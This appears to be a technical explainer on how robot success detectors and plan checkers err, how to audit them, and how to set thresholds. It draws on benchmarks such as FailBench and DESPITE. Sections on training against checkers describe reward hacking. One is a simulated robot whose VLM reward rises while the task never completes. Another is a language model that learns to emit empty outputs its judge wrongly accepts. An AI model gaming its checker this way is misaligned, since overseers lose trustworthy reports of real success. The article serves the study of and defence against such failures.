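Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, can make a useless detector look good. If 80% of the recordings show failures, a detector that always answers "failure" is 80% accurate. Balanced accuracy avoids this by scoring successes and failures separately and averaging the two:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of successes judged successful + share of failures judged failed)

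A detector that always gives the same answer scores 0.5, as does one that guesses at random.

Navasardyan and colleagues tested RoboFAC-7B, a detector with a published accuracy of 80.6%. About 80% of the recordings used to measure that accuracy were failures, so a detector that always reported failure would have scored about 80%. On 30 failures and 30 successes from the same source, RoboFAC-7B judged all 30 failures correctly but also called 28 of the successes failures. Its balanced accuracy was ½ × (2/30 + 30/30), or 0.53.

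### Thirteen detectors on fourteen sources

Most tests of success detectors use recordings from a single laboratory, often the one that trained the detector. FailBench, which Navasardyan and colleagues released in September 2026, combines 1,176 failures and 1,021 successes from 14 public sources, 12 real-world and two simulated. It keeps each source's original labels. Three-quarters of the failures were unplanned, and the rest were staged or made by altering recordings of successful attempts.

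Each of 13 detectors received the instruction and the recording and judged whether the task had succeeded. The table gives each detector's balanced accuracy, first averaged over 13 sources and then for the hardest source, which consists of 124 attempts to assemble or take apart pieces on a standard test board. The average excludes a fourteenth source because it contains only failures, so balanced accuracy can't be calculated for it.

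| Detector | Type | Average | Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | General | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | General | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | General | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Guardian | Failure detector | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward-8B | Failure detector | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Trained for robotics | 0.61 | 0.49 |
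| ViFailback-8B | Failure detector | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | Trained for robotics | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking | General | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Failure detector | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | Failure detector | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The best detector was wrong about one time in four. Its score ranged from 0.60 to 0.90 depending on the source, so the average doesn't reliably predict how well it would do on a particular robot.

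Assembly is hard to judge because success depends on contact. A peg that stops a millimetre short looks much like one that is fully seated, and the difference may cover only a few dozen pixels. The 0.60 limit is approximate. In a later run, Gemma scored 0.61 on the same recordings, and 0.65 when the researchers blacked out everything except the decisive area. With 124 recordings, differences of this size could be due to chance.

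### Why specialised training did not help

Every specialised failure detector scored below every general model except the smallest. Some of the general models are larger or newer, so Navasardyan and colleagues also compared each specialised detector with the model its developers started from. All five detectors scored lower than their starting models, three by 4 to 9 points and two by 0.3 points or less, which is effectively a tie. Guardian was one of the two near-ties, scoring 0.627 against 0.629. Without the two sources from its own developers, Guardian scored 0.596 and its starting model scored 0.639.

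Chen's results suggest that specialised training helps mainly on familiar robots. Training raised the RoboJev detector's balanced accuracy from 88.1% to 95.2% on new recordings of a robot arm that was in the training data, but lowered it slightly, from 79.4% to 78.2%, on unfamiliar robots and laboratories. A detector for a single robot may therefore benefit from training on that robot's recordings, but there is little reason to expect the gain to carry over to another robot.

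### Do detectors lean toward "success"?

Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer "success" when the evidence is unclear. They read Gemma-4-31B-it's reasoning and found cases in which the reasoning included a doubt but the model still answered "success". In one recording, an apple fell from the gripper and the bowl stayed empty, yet Gemma's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. In another, Gemma again answered "success" when one camera appeared to show the gripper holding some grapes but two others showed them on the table.

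The researchers read only a small share of the errors, without a fixed procedure, and warn that these observations have no statistical support. Their figures suggest Gemma didn't lean toward "success" overall. RoboFAC-7B rejected nearly every success, so the errors Gemma shares with it must mostly be successes that Gemma also rejected. The size of that overlap implies about two-thirds of Gemma's errors were false rejections. The same calculation gives less than a third for Gemini 3 Flash, so Gemini seems to have leaned toward "success". On the source that contains only failures, Gemini caught 40% and Gemma 73%.

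In a separate test, reported in *OSCAR* (2026), GPT-5 more often made the opposite error, rejecting successes. It judged 100 real-robot clips, half of them successes, and agreed with the human label on 78. It rejected 17 of the 50 successes but passed only 5 of the 50 failures. Which error is more common seems to depend on the model, and probably on the prompt and the recordings too. The *OSCAR* prompt, for example, asked for a progress score and a reason as well as a verdict.

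### More reasoning, or a closer view

Gemma's wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its right ones, averaging 1,868 characters against 1,464. Navasardyan and colleagues take this as evidence that more reasoning does not fix the errors. The comparison does show that the model wasn't failing because it reasoned too briefly on hard cases. But hard cases would lead to longer reasoning anyway, so the comparison can't show what would happen if the model reasoned for longer about the same recording.

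Pacaud and colleagues ran a more direct test. Training Guardian on written reasoning raised its accuracy from 80% to 81% on outcomes and from 78% to 83% on plans, even when it answered without writing out its reasoning. Writing out the reasoning before each answer added only one or two more points and increased the time per answer from 0.68 to 4.3 seconds.

Changing the picture helped more reliably in FailBench. Navasardyan and colleagues showed Gemini 3 Flash four frames and the instruction, and had it draw a box around the area needed to judge the outcome. They then cropped the recording to that box and had the same model judge it. They did not crop images from moving cameras, such as those on the wrist.

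Cropping raised average balanced accuracy by 2.3 points, from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. The largest gain, nearly 11 points, was on a simulated source with small objects in a wide view. On two other sources the score fell by 4 points or more, perhaps because the crop removed something needed for the verdict. The score on assembly rose by only 2.3 points, to 0.59.

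How a program combines several camera views can matter even more. Pacaud and colleagues' detector judged outcomes with 74% accuracy when they tiled the views into one large image, and with 83% accuracy when they sent the same views as separate images.

### Newer models

FailBench's 13 detectors include none of the strongest models of late 2026. Chen tested three of those models on two sets of recordings, giving each model four frames per attempt. One set shows a low-cost arm, the SO-101, and the other comes from eight combinations of laboratory, robot and camera.

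| Model | SO-101 arm | Other robots and laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

FailBench draws on both collections, and its best scores on them were 0.78 and 0.83. The newer models therefore look much better on the first collection and no better on the second, but the samples differ. Chen's SO-101 recordings came from seven robot controllers, while FailBench kept only those from the most successful controller, whose failures may be harder to see. FailBench also left out attempts in the second collection that were labelled as partly successful.

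GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 96.3% on Chen's 80 recorded attempts to unclip a cable or put a ring on a peg. Newer models can evidently judge some tasks that involve fitting parts together, but Chen did not test them on the assembly board where the older models did little better than guessing.

Chen also had a person label 200 videos from public robot datasets, and 65 were too unclear to judge. The three newer models were right 93–94% of the time on the remaining 135, but a robot's detector would face the unclear cases too.

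### Judging plans and judging outcomes

FailBench tests whether a detector can judge outcomes, so a high score does not show that the detector can recognise a bad plan before the robot acts. Pacaud and colleagues tested both abilities on recordings of real robots and people that Guardian had not trained on. The figures are plain accuracy.

| Test set | Guardian: outcomes | Guardian: plans | GPT-4o: outcomes | GPT-4o: plans |
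|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFail | 86% | 70% | 80% | 67% |
| UR5-Fail | 77% | 89% | 77% | 85% |
| RoboVQA | 85% | – | 79% | – |

Plans were harder to judge than outcomes on RoboFail and easier on UR5-Fail. RoboFail has only 30 plans, so a score of 70% means 21 correct answers. In UR5-Fail, the outcomes came from a robot's own attempts. The researchers made the bad plans by altering correct ones, as they had for Guardian's training data. Guardian's familiarity with such errors can't fully explain the results, because GPT-4o had no such training and shows the same pattern. A missing or swapped step may be easier to notice than a poor grasp.

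Navasardyan and colleagues argue that scoring the two abilities together averages "a nearly solved task with an unsolved one". The RoboFail result makes "nearly solved" doubtful. The 89% on UR5-Fail also doesn't cover geometric faults, because the altered plans contain none.

### What wrong verdicts do to the robot

Hu and colleagues studied how much a success detector's mistakes affect the rest of the system. In their simulation, a VLM gives a two-armed robot one short command at a time, and a learned controller carries it out. The detector decides when a command is complete and the VLM should give the next one. Using the detector instead of returning to the VLM every eight seconds raised success from 52% to 57% on long tasks, and from 73% to 81% on tasks with indirect instructions such as "put the sourest fruit in the bowl". It made no clear difference on short tasks.

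They then corrupted the verdicts at rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, testing false "success" and false "failure" separately. At 10%, the errors did no harm. At higher rates, false "success" reduced performance drastically, while false "failure" had only a moderate effect.

In the mug example, suppose the gripper misses the mug but the detector reports success. The planner sends the robot to the cupboard, and every later step depends on a mug that is still on the table. If the robot has the mug but the detector reports failure, the controller continues the pick-up command a little longer. The next check will probably be correct, and the robot will have lost a few seconds.

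Repeated checks widen this gap, because a single false "success" ends a step early. If the detector checks five times before the robot has grasped the mug, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false "success" is 41% at a 10% error rate and 83% at 30%. False "failures" at a rate of 50% would delay the next step by only one check on average.

The 10% rate did no harm, even with a 41% chance of stopping early. The planner probably recovered because it looks at the scene again before each command and can repeat the last one. A planner that follows a fixed list without looking again could not recover this way. Hu and colleagues also found that returning to the planner more often generally improved success.

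False "failures" may do more harm on a real robot than they did in this experiment. Hu and colleagues point out that they corrupted each verdict independently, whereas a real detector can make the same mistake many times in a row. The command may then run for a very long time.

A false report of failure can also make a robot repeat a step that had succeeded, and perhaps knock over a cup that is already in place. Pacaud and colleagues ran three tasks on a real arm, first in normal conditions and then with people moving or swapping objects partway through. They made Guardian by training the general VLM in the table. Both versions check plans as well as outcomes.

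| Checker | Normal conditions | With disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| General VLM | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

The general VLM helped a great deal when people interfered. It seems to have lowered performance somewhat when they didn't, although a difference of six runs could be chance. Pacaud and colleagues attribute the drop to the VLM's difficulty in telling success from failure.

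### Failures that the robot recorded as successes

Robots often check their own success with a simple test based on joint or gripper readings. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, studied what happens when such a check is wrong. In simulation, two robot arms passed a cube between them or inserted a peg into a socket. Bedi shifted and turned the objects slightly and varied their friction so that some attempts failed naturally. Bedi then kept 500 attempts per task that the robot had recorded as successes. Of these, 238 cube transfers and 159 peg insertions had actually failed.

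Bedi then trained one detector on the arms' joint velocities and another on the object's position and size in the final camera image. The table shows the share of hidden failures each detector caught.

| Task | Joint data | Camera |
|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | 97% | 99% |
| Peg insertion | 65% | 94% |

A failed transfer changed the load on the arm, so it showed up much more clearly in the joint data than a missed insertion did. The joint-data detector also wrongly rejected 19% of the successful insertions, compared with 1% for the camera.

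Bedi regards the joint-data results as an upper limit. The simulator had no sensor noise, and the differences between success and failure were around one part in a thousand, too small for a real robot's sensors to detect reliably. The script controlling the arms also steered toward the peg's true position, so the arms' movements contained clues that another controller might not produce.

The camera reached 94% on peg insertion, while the best models in FailBench did little better than guessing on assembly. Bedi's test may have been easier because the failed pegs in the simulation ended up visibly away from the socket, and because the detector had trained on the same task with clean, simulated images. A peg that sits in the socket but not quite deep enough would be a much harder test.

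The high failure rates come from the disturbances that Bedi chose and from a loose success check, so they can't be used to estimate how often real robots mislabel their attempts. Still, any robot that checks a grasp only by whether the arm finished its movement risks mislabeling it.

### When to check, and what to ask

Checking at fixed intervals gives a VLM many chances to report success too early. *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (Choe, Sangeetha and colleagues, 2026) uses the robot's sensors to decide when to check. In its simulated household tasks, conventional software drives the robot between places and a learned controller handles the objects. If the gripper closes and stops before its fingers meet, it is probably holding something, so the program sends an image to a VLM to check whether the pick-up is complete. When the gripper releases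 an object, the program uses the VLM to check the placement.

In one run, the system used a VLM to check at a fixed time whether the robot had picked up a rubbish bin. The VLM returned "yes" when the bin was in view but the gripper hadn't closed. The sensor-based check ran after the gripper had closed and stopped, and used the wrist camera's view of the bin.

The researchers compared the two methods on 12 tasks, scoring each run by the share of the task's goals the robot achieved. Replacing the sensor-based trigger with a check every ten seconds cut the average score by 47%, from 0.29 to 0.16, only slightly above the 0.14 that the learned controller achieved with no planner or checks. Some of the loss may come from the camera view, because the trigger also selects which image the VLM sees.

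They reduce the number of checks further by testing only the final state of a group of steps. The program has to catch any failure before the robot drives away, so it checks the last handling step before each drive. In the mug example, it would check that the mug is in the gripper before the robot leaves the table. At the cupboard, the robot could open the door and place the mug, and the program would then check only that the mug is on the shelf. If it is, the door must have opened. The drawback is that the program wouldn't detect a shut door until the robot had tried to put the mug through it.

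The wording of the question also matters. Choe and colleagues ask about a state, such as "there is one soda can in the trash can", rather than an action, such as whether the robot put it there. One image can be enough to check the state, but checking the action requires knowing what happened earlier. With a state question, the program can still pass a step that the robot didn't perform, for example if the trash can already contained a soda can, so it would need to compare the number of cans before and after the step.

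If a step runs out of time without passing its check, their program marks it as failed and moves on. That is sensible when a task has several separate goals, such as collecting toys from different rooms. It would be risky for the mug task, where the next step depends on the failed one, because the robot would drive to the cupboard without the mug.

### Adding touch and force

Gripper and force readings can settle some questions that images leave open. A 300-gram mug adds about 3 newtons to the load on the wrist, so a force sensor there can show whether the robot has lifted something of roughly the right weight. When the robot lowers the mug onto a shelf, the load should fall as the shelf takes the weight. Neither reading shows whether it is the right mug or the right shelf, so the robot still needs a camera.

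Hu and colleagues found that contact information helped their planner. With camera images alone, the robot completed 39% of long tasks. Adding a text description of the scene raised this to 52% if the description listed which objects were touching, but lowered it to 36% if it didn't. The simulator supplied perfect contact data, which real touch sensors would not. On a real robot without contact data, their best system still placed 12 of 15 pieces of fruit correctly, compared with 9 for a simpler version.

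There is less evidence that force readings improve success detection itself. Bedi added force data to the joint-data detector and saw no measurable difference, but the simulator was noise-free, so the joint data may already have contained the same information. Four of FailBench's sources recorded force or sound, but Navasardyan and colleagues gave the detectors only images and the instruction. The benchmark therefore doesn't yet show how much of the gap on assembly tasks those recordings could close.

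## Measure how often the checks are wrong

A benchmark score measures how well a checker works on other people's robots, and Navasardyan and colleagues found that scores vary widely from one source to another. Engineers who want to rely on a checker in their own kitchen therefore have to measure its errors there.

### An audit, step by step

The same procedure works for plan checkers, constraint detectors and success detectors.

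1. Record the exact version of the checker, including its model, prompt and thresholds. A published description may not match the running code. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, lists eight papers whose released code contains a different value from the paper. In one case, the paper penalises errors in an object's rotation, but the code sets those errors to zero.
2. Collect cases from the robot's own scenes while the checker runs silently. The software records each verdict without acting on it, so the engineer also learns how rejected plans turn out. Plans that could break something go to a simulator or a person instead.
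3. Have people label each case without seeing the verdict, and have a second person label a sample. The team behind *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) rechecked the labels on about 27% of nearly 2,700 real robot attempts.
4. Count false acceptances and false rejections separately.
5. Repeat the count on rooms, objects and days that played no part in development. Splitting one recording's frames at random is not enough, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.
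6. Run the robot with and without the checker from the same starting arrangements.
7. Attribute each remaining failure to the plan, the check or the execution.

The counts in step 4 give two rates, which *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines for automatic checkers in general:

false-acceptance rate = bad cases accepted ÷ all bad cases

false-rejection rate = good cases rejected ÷ all good cases

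Step 2 covers every verdict because auditing only the rejected plans can find false rejections but not false acceptances. In step 6, both versions need the same number of attempts, or the comparison will mostly measure the benefit of retrying. One fair control is a checker that rejects plans at random, at the same rate as the real one.

Step 7 can assign one failure to two places.

| What the engineer finds | Where the fault lies |
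|---|---|
| A bad plan passed | Plan and check |
| The checker refused good plans until the attempts ran out | Check |
| A good plan passed, and the robot dropped the mug | Execution |
| The robot dropped the mug, and the success detector passed the step | Execution and check |

If a collision checker accepts a path through a kettle because the kettle is missing from its scene model, that still counts as a false acceptance, with a note that the object detector needs fixing.

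When a check fails, people tend to blame the model first. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in a software project's automatic checks. The developers had initially blamed the language model for all but one of them, and 24 of the 28 rejected correct work. The developers now solve each case by the prescribed route to confirm that the pass mark is reachable. A robot engineer could do the same by steering the arm through the task by hand and seeing whether the checker passes the attempt.

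### How common failures are

Suppose a robot takes 1,000 steps, 100 of which fail, and a success detector correctly judges 77% of the failures and 77% of the successes. Its balanced accuracy is 77%, equal to the best average in FailBench.

| | Detector accepts | Detector raises an alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step succeeded | 693 | 207 | 900 |
| Step failed | 23 | 77 | 100 |
| Total | 716 | 284 | 1,000 |

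Of the 716 accepted steps, 23 (3.2%) failed, compared with 10% of all steps. But only 77 of the 284 alarms (27%) were real. Most alarms were false because successes outnumbered failures nine to one.

Failure rates vary widely between robots, as two of FailBench's sources show. In RH20T, where people steered the arms, 6.7% of the labelled attempts failed. In *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), where learned controllers had to move objects between bins, 94% of the attempts available to FailBench failed, apparently mostly by running out of time. The table applies the same 77% detector to each source.

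| Share of attempts that fail | Alarms that are real | Accepted attempts that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7% (RH20T) | 19% | 2.1% |
| 10% (the example) | 27% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 77% | 23% |
| 94% (PhAIL) | 98% | 83% |

Detectors with the same balanced accuracy can differ in how many failures they miss and how many false alarms they raise. A detector that catches 60% of failures and accepts 94% of successes also has a balanced accuracy of 77%. In the 1,000-step example, it would miss 40 failures instead of 23, but 53% of its alarms would be real. Whether that is better depends on how much harm a missed failure would do.

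### Trying again until something passes

Suppose the shelf is out of reach, so no feasible plan exists, and the checker wrongly accepts 5% of bad plans. If the tries are independent, then:

chance that a bad plan has passed within n tries = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

If a check wrongly accepts 5% of bad plans and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 23% after five bad plans and 64% after 20. Wang and colleagues set a limit of 20 tries in their box-packing test. Keeping the chance to 5% over 20 bad plans would require a false-acceptance rate of 0.26%.

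When feasible plans do exist, the risk depends on how often the planner finds one. If the checker accepts every good plan:

share of accepted plans that are bad = b × f ÷ (b × f + g)

Here g and b are the shares of good and bad plans, and f is the false-acceptance rate. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, about 13% of the model's tries were good. With f at 5%, a quarter of the accepted plans would be bad. If 60% of tries were good, 3% of the accepted plans would be bad. Allowing more tries produces more accepted plans but doesn't make each one more likely to be good.

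Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in language models writing code. They used a small set of tests as the fallible checker and a larger hidden set to determine which programs worked. Among programs that passed the small set, those from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of tries was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero. The models are now old, but the same calculation applies to any planner.

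A plan accepted after many rejections is also more likely to be bad than one accepted early. Suppose 80% of tasks are solvable, the planner finds a good plan for a solvable task in 30% of tries, and the checker has the same error rates as before. A plan accepted on the first try is bad 14% of the time. After ten rejections, most of the tasks still without an accepted plan are impossible, and the next accepted plan is bad 61% of the time. Logging the try number with each accepted plan would let an engineer see this.

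In practice, tries are rarely independent. A collision checker gives the same result every time for an unchanged plan, so rechecking that plan adds no risk. But if the scene model is missing a kettle, a planner that keeps varying its path may soon find one that passes the check and goes through the kettle.

### What ten attempts can show

In one of Wang and colleagues' conditions, the planner succeeded in six of ten attempts with feedback and four of ten without. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with a result. The interval is 26% to 88% for six in ten and 12% to 74% for four in ten, using the exact binomial method.

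The overlap is so large that the test can't show which version is better. If both versions had a true success rate of 50%, a gap of two or more successes would appear in about half of all such tests. Ten attempts can reveal only very large differences. If one version succeeded four times in ten, the other would have to succeed all ten times for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level, as nine successes would just miss it.

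*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calculates that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true success rates of 60% and 70% requires about 356 attempts per version. The same formula gives 97 per version for 40% and 60%. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 attempts for conclusions about a single task. *Physical AI* also notes that 20 successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true rate of 83.2%. A checker that catches all 20 staged failures might therefore still miss one in six.

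Few researchers work at that scale. Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 recent papers on learned robot controllers and found that 10–20 attempts per condition was typical. None of the 13 reported confidence intervals.

Testing both versions on the same cases gives a more precise comparison from the same number of attempts. Only the cases on which they differ count. In FailBench's test, cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong. If cropping had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would have occurred only 0.15% of the time.

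Recording completion times also helps, especially for a checker whose false alarms slow the robot without making it fail. Arkhangelskiy compares the whole spread of completion times and counts an unrecoverable failure as infinitely slow. This method distinguished one pair of controllers with 25 attempts per object, while a test of success rates would need 600–1,500 to detect a five-point difference. How many attempts this saves depends on the controllers. Arkhangelskiy's most important recommendation is to alternate the versions in random order within a session, without telling the operator which is running.

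Running ten attempts, finding no clear difference, and running ten more raises the risk of a false finding, because each extra test is another chance for a random difference to look significant. If an engineer tests after each of five equal batches and stops at the first significant result, the risk rises from 5% to about 14%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that accounts for repeated checking. The engineer sets a maximum number of attempts in advance and can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The test needed up to 32% fewer attempts than earlier methods of this kind.

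### When a second checker helps

Suppose two success detectors each miss 23% of failures and reject 23% of good steps, and the robot continues only if both accept. If their errors are independent, the pair misses only 5.3% of failures but rejects 41% of good steps. In the 1,000-step example, missed failures fall from 23 to about 5, while false alarms rise from 207 to 366. If the robot instead continues when either detector accepts, missed failures rise and false alarms fall. If the detectors always make the same mistakes, adding the second has no effect on either error rate.

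For each pair of their 13 detectors, Navasardyan and colleagues divided the number of recordings that both misjudged by the number that at least one misjudged. The average was 0.28. They read this as a sign that the detectors fail on different recordings, but it should be compared with the overlap expected if errors were independent. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-4-31B-it were each wrong on about a quarter of the recordings, so independent errors would give an overlap of about 0.14, but the actual overlap was 0.27. Gemini's errors overlapped almost as much (0.26) with those of GPT-4o, which comes from a different company.

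A majority vote of the three strongest detectors scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best detector alone, at roughly three times the cost. If the three detectors had made independent errors, the vote would have scored about 0.83. On assembly recordings, the vote scored only 0.55.

Shared mistakes limit how much voting can help. The researchers count 134 recordings misjudged "by any" of the three, which must mean by all three, since each misjudged several hundred. If their errors were independent, all three would have misjudged the same recording only about 40 times.

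A second checker is more useful when it uses a different source of evidence from the first, such as a force sensor alongside a camera, because the two checkers' errors then have different causes.

### When one model plans and checks

The dependence is strongest when a single model writes the plan and then judges it. If the model misreads a shut drawer as open, it will probably leave out the step that opens the drawer and then approve the plan. The same model can still catch a slip such as placing an object before picking it up when prompted separately to check the plan, because it doesn't need new information about the scene to notice the mistake.

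Suppose 60% of a model's bad plans come from misreading the scene. If the model repeats every misreading when it checks its plans but catches 90% of its other mistakes, it will accept 64% of the bad plans. An audit that used bad plans made by deleting or swapping steps would measure a false-acceptance rate of only 10%. The test cases should therefore include mistakes that this planner actually made. The checker should also have a new camera view or a sensor reading that the planner lacked.

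### A threshold with a stated error rate

Many checkers return a score, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as too high. Conformal prediction uses past errors to set that threshold so that a stated error rate holds for new cases. For example, if a monitor gives each run a risk score, an engineer can use this method to set a threshold that raises alarms on at most 5% of successful runs.

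1. Collect 99 successful runs that the monitor did not train on, and record the highest risk score in each.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Use the 95th as the threshold, and raise an alarm above it.

If the next successful run comes from the same pool, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Five of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. This holds for any distribution of scores, as long as old and new cases are interchangeable, a condition called exchangeability.

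The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, because the runs used to set the threshold were successes. A monitor that produced random scores would also meet the 5% target, but would catch only 5% of failures. The 5% is also an average. A threshold set from 99 runs could easily have a false-alarm rate anywhere from 2% to 10%, and the rate can differ between objects. If a fifth of the runs involve glasses, the monitor could meet the target while raising false alarms on a quarter of those runs and on none of the others.

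The same method can give early warnings. Wan and colleagues describe checks that predict the robot's path and measure by what margin it satisfies a rule, such as that the gripper must close within 25 cm of the table. If 95% of past predictions were off by no more than 4 cm, the program can warn whenever the predicted distance exceeds 21 cm.

### Why a new kitchen or a trained planner breaks the guarantee

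In a new kitchen, glare might raise every risk score. The old threshold could then cause alarms on 30% of successful runs, because those runs no longer resemble the 99. Wan and colleagues give the example of SAFE, a monitor that reads a controller's internal signals. Its threshold is set on familiar tasks, so the guarantee can fail on unfamiliar ones. The direct remedy is to collect labelled runs in the new kitchen and reset the threshold. Some methods keep adjusting it as results arrive, but they guarantee an error rate only in the long run.

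Choosing plans by their scores also breaks exchangeability, even in the same kitchen. As with retries, a threshold that passes 5% of ordinary bad plans will pass far more than 5% if a program searches 20 plans for one that scores well.

Training the planner on the checker's verdicts is a much longer search for plans the checker accepts. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a simulated robot practised assembling a nut, with a VLM's yes-or-no verdicts as its reward. The VLM often answered "yes" too early. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

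Consistent mistakes are more dangerous here than random ones, because the model can learn to trigger them repeatedly during training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of experiments on language models, notes that a consistent false acceptance does harm only if the model can produce the outputs that trigger it. In one of the experiments, training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs after the model learned to produce answers that its judge wrongly accepted, and 88% of the false acceptances were empty outputs. Similarly, a robot might learn to stop with its hand hiding the shelf if the VLM tends to accept that view.

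An engineer can look for a checker's weaknesses before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* describes a search for wrong inputs that a checker accepts. The search requires running the checker repeatedly but doesn't require access to its code. During training, an exact checker can run alongside the flawed one. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports training a language model against deliberately degraded checkers while an exact checker scored every attempt, so the reward could be compared with the correct score at each step. A robot simulator can serve as the exact checker because it records where every object is.

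### Do cheaper verdicts deserve less trust?

In their survey, *No Free Checker*, Wan and colleagues compare about 150 checkers on availability and credibility. Availability is how easily, early and often a checker can give verdicts. Credibility is how well a high score indicates that the robot did the task. They argue that credibility falls as availability rises.

A check can draw on four sources of judgment. People can judge almost any task but are slow and expensive. Written rules take little effort to apply but work only where they match the task and the scene. Learned models can judge many tasks frequently, with errors that depend on their training data. Signals from inside the robot's own model, such as its uncertainty, take almost no extra computation, but the model can have low uncertainty even when it misses a failure.

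The argument is strongest on timing, because a check made before the robot moves can't detect a mug that slips later. The argument also fits some comparisons between learned checkers. For example, GPT-6 Astra answered Li and colleagues' questions about a robot's progress more accurately but far more slowly than a model built for speed.

The argument that verdicts are hard to obtain applies less well to rule-based checks. A collision test takes a fraction of a millisecond and can be more reliable than a person at judging a gap of a few millimetres. The test still depends on the scene model, and while a simulator supplies exact positions, a real kitchen needs cameras and calibration. This supports the argument only in a changed form, in which the hard part is measuring the scene rather than reaching the verdict. Even then, a reading of the gap between the gripper's fingers is immediate, easy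 to get and good evidence that the robot is holding something.

The survey also does not test all four kinds of checker on the same cases. It concludes that researchers have least often established the credibility of learned checkers and internal signals, but it does not show that their credibility is low. The trade-off is therefore reasonable to suspect by default, but an audit can show that it does not hold for a particular checker.

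Wan and colleagues ask authors to report nine measures to make such claims easier to compare. The last three apply when a planner trains against the checker or the robot needs the checker's approval to act.

| Measure | What to report |
|---|---|
| Independent attempts | The number behind every success rate |
| Errors by type | False acceptances and false rejections, with the number of labels for each |
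| Type of attempt | Whether a person, a script or the controller under test moved the robot |
| Agreement with people | How often the checker matches human labels, and how often two people match |
| Calibration | The gap between the score and the actual success rate at that score |
| Transfer to another robot | Error on a new robot minus error on the training robots |
| Gain that transfers | The share of the improvement that other checkers confirm |
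| Error over training | The checker's error on attempts from before and after training |
| False acceptances under search | Bad cases that a deliberate search gets past the checker |

Measuring how much of a planner's gain transfers requires a panel of checkers that the planner never trained against. Suppose the average score from the training checker rises from 40% to 80%, while the panel's average rises from 40% to 50%. Then 10 of the 40 points, or a quarter of the gain, transfer. If the panel shares the training checker's weaknesses, as FailBench's detectors partly did, that quarter may be an overestimate.

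## Decide what the robot may do after a plan passes

Suppose a robot has to put a knife in a drawer, and a person is standing beside the route. The arm can carry the knife blade-first past the person with 5 cm to spare. This is a bad plan, even though it does what the user asked and the collision checker accepts the path because nothing touches.

Someone who reads "passed" in a log may take it to mean that the plan is feasible, that it does what the user wanted, or that it is safe, which are separate claims.

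| Plan | Feasible? | What the user wanted? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the mug on the counter because the shelf is out of reach | Yes | No | Yes |
| Carry the knife blade-first past a person | Yes | Yes | No |
| Warm soup by setting its plastic bowl on a hot burner | Yes | No, the bowl melts | No |

Geometry supports only the first claim. The second requires comparing the plan's result with the instruction, and the third requires knowing what blades and heat do.

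A result labelled "safety" may cover very few hazards. In *Safe Planner*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict how many collisions each skill would cause, then gave GPT-4V the skills ranked from safest to least safe. Averaged over six simulated conditions, collisions fell from 4.7 to 3.0, while task success stayed at about two-thirds. The experiment defined safety only as avoiding collisions, so the knife plan would have counted as completely safe.

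### Test whether models recognise the danger

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents DESPITE, a benchmark that scores planning and danger avoidance separately. Each task gives the language model a text description of the available actions and the scene, including facts such as "child near table". The benchmark also contains danger rules hidden from the model. For example, putting a knife on the table adds one to a danger counter if a child is near. A program runs through the plan and checks whether it reaches the goal and whether the counter stays at zero. DESPITE calls a plan feasible if its steps are possible in that order and reach the goal, but it doesn't test whether the robot can reach the objects or avoid collisions.

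The researchers tested 23 models on 1,044 hard tasks. Gemini 3 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for only 0.4% of the tasks, but its plans were dangerous for about 28%. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting did best, with 81.4% of its feasible plans being safe, compared with 48.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Better planning can increase the number of dangerous plans a robot can carry out. With reasoning switched on, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp produced feasible plans on 99.3% of tasks, up from 51.5%. Its safe plans rose from about 19% to 56% of tasks, but its feasible but dangerous plans also rose, from about 33% to 43%. A repair loop that fixes only feasibility could have the same effect, because it makes some dangerous plans work that would otherwise have failed.

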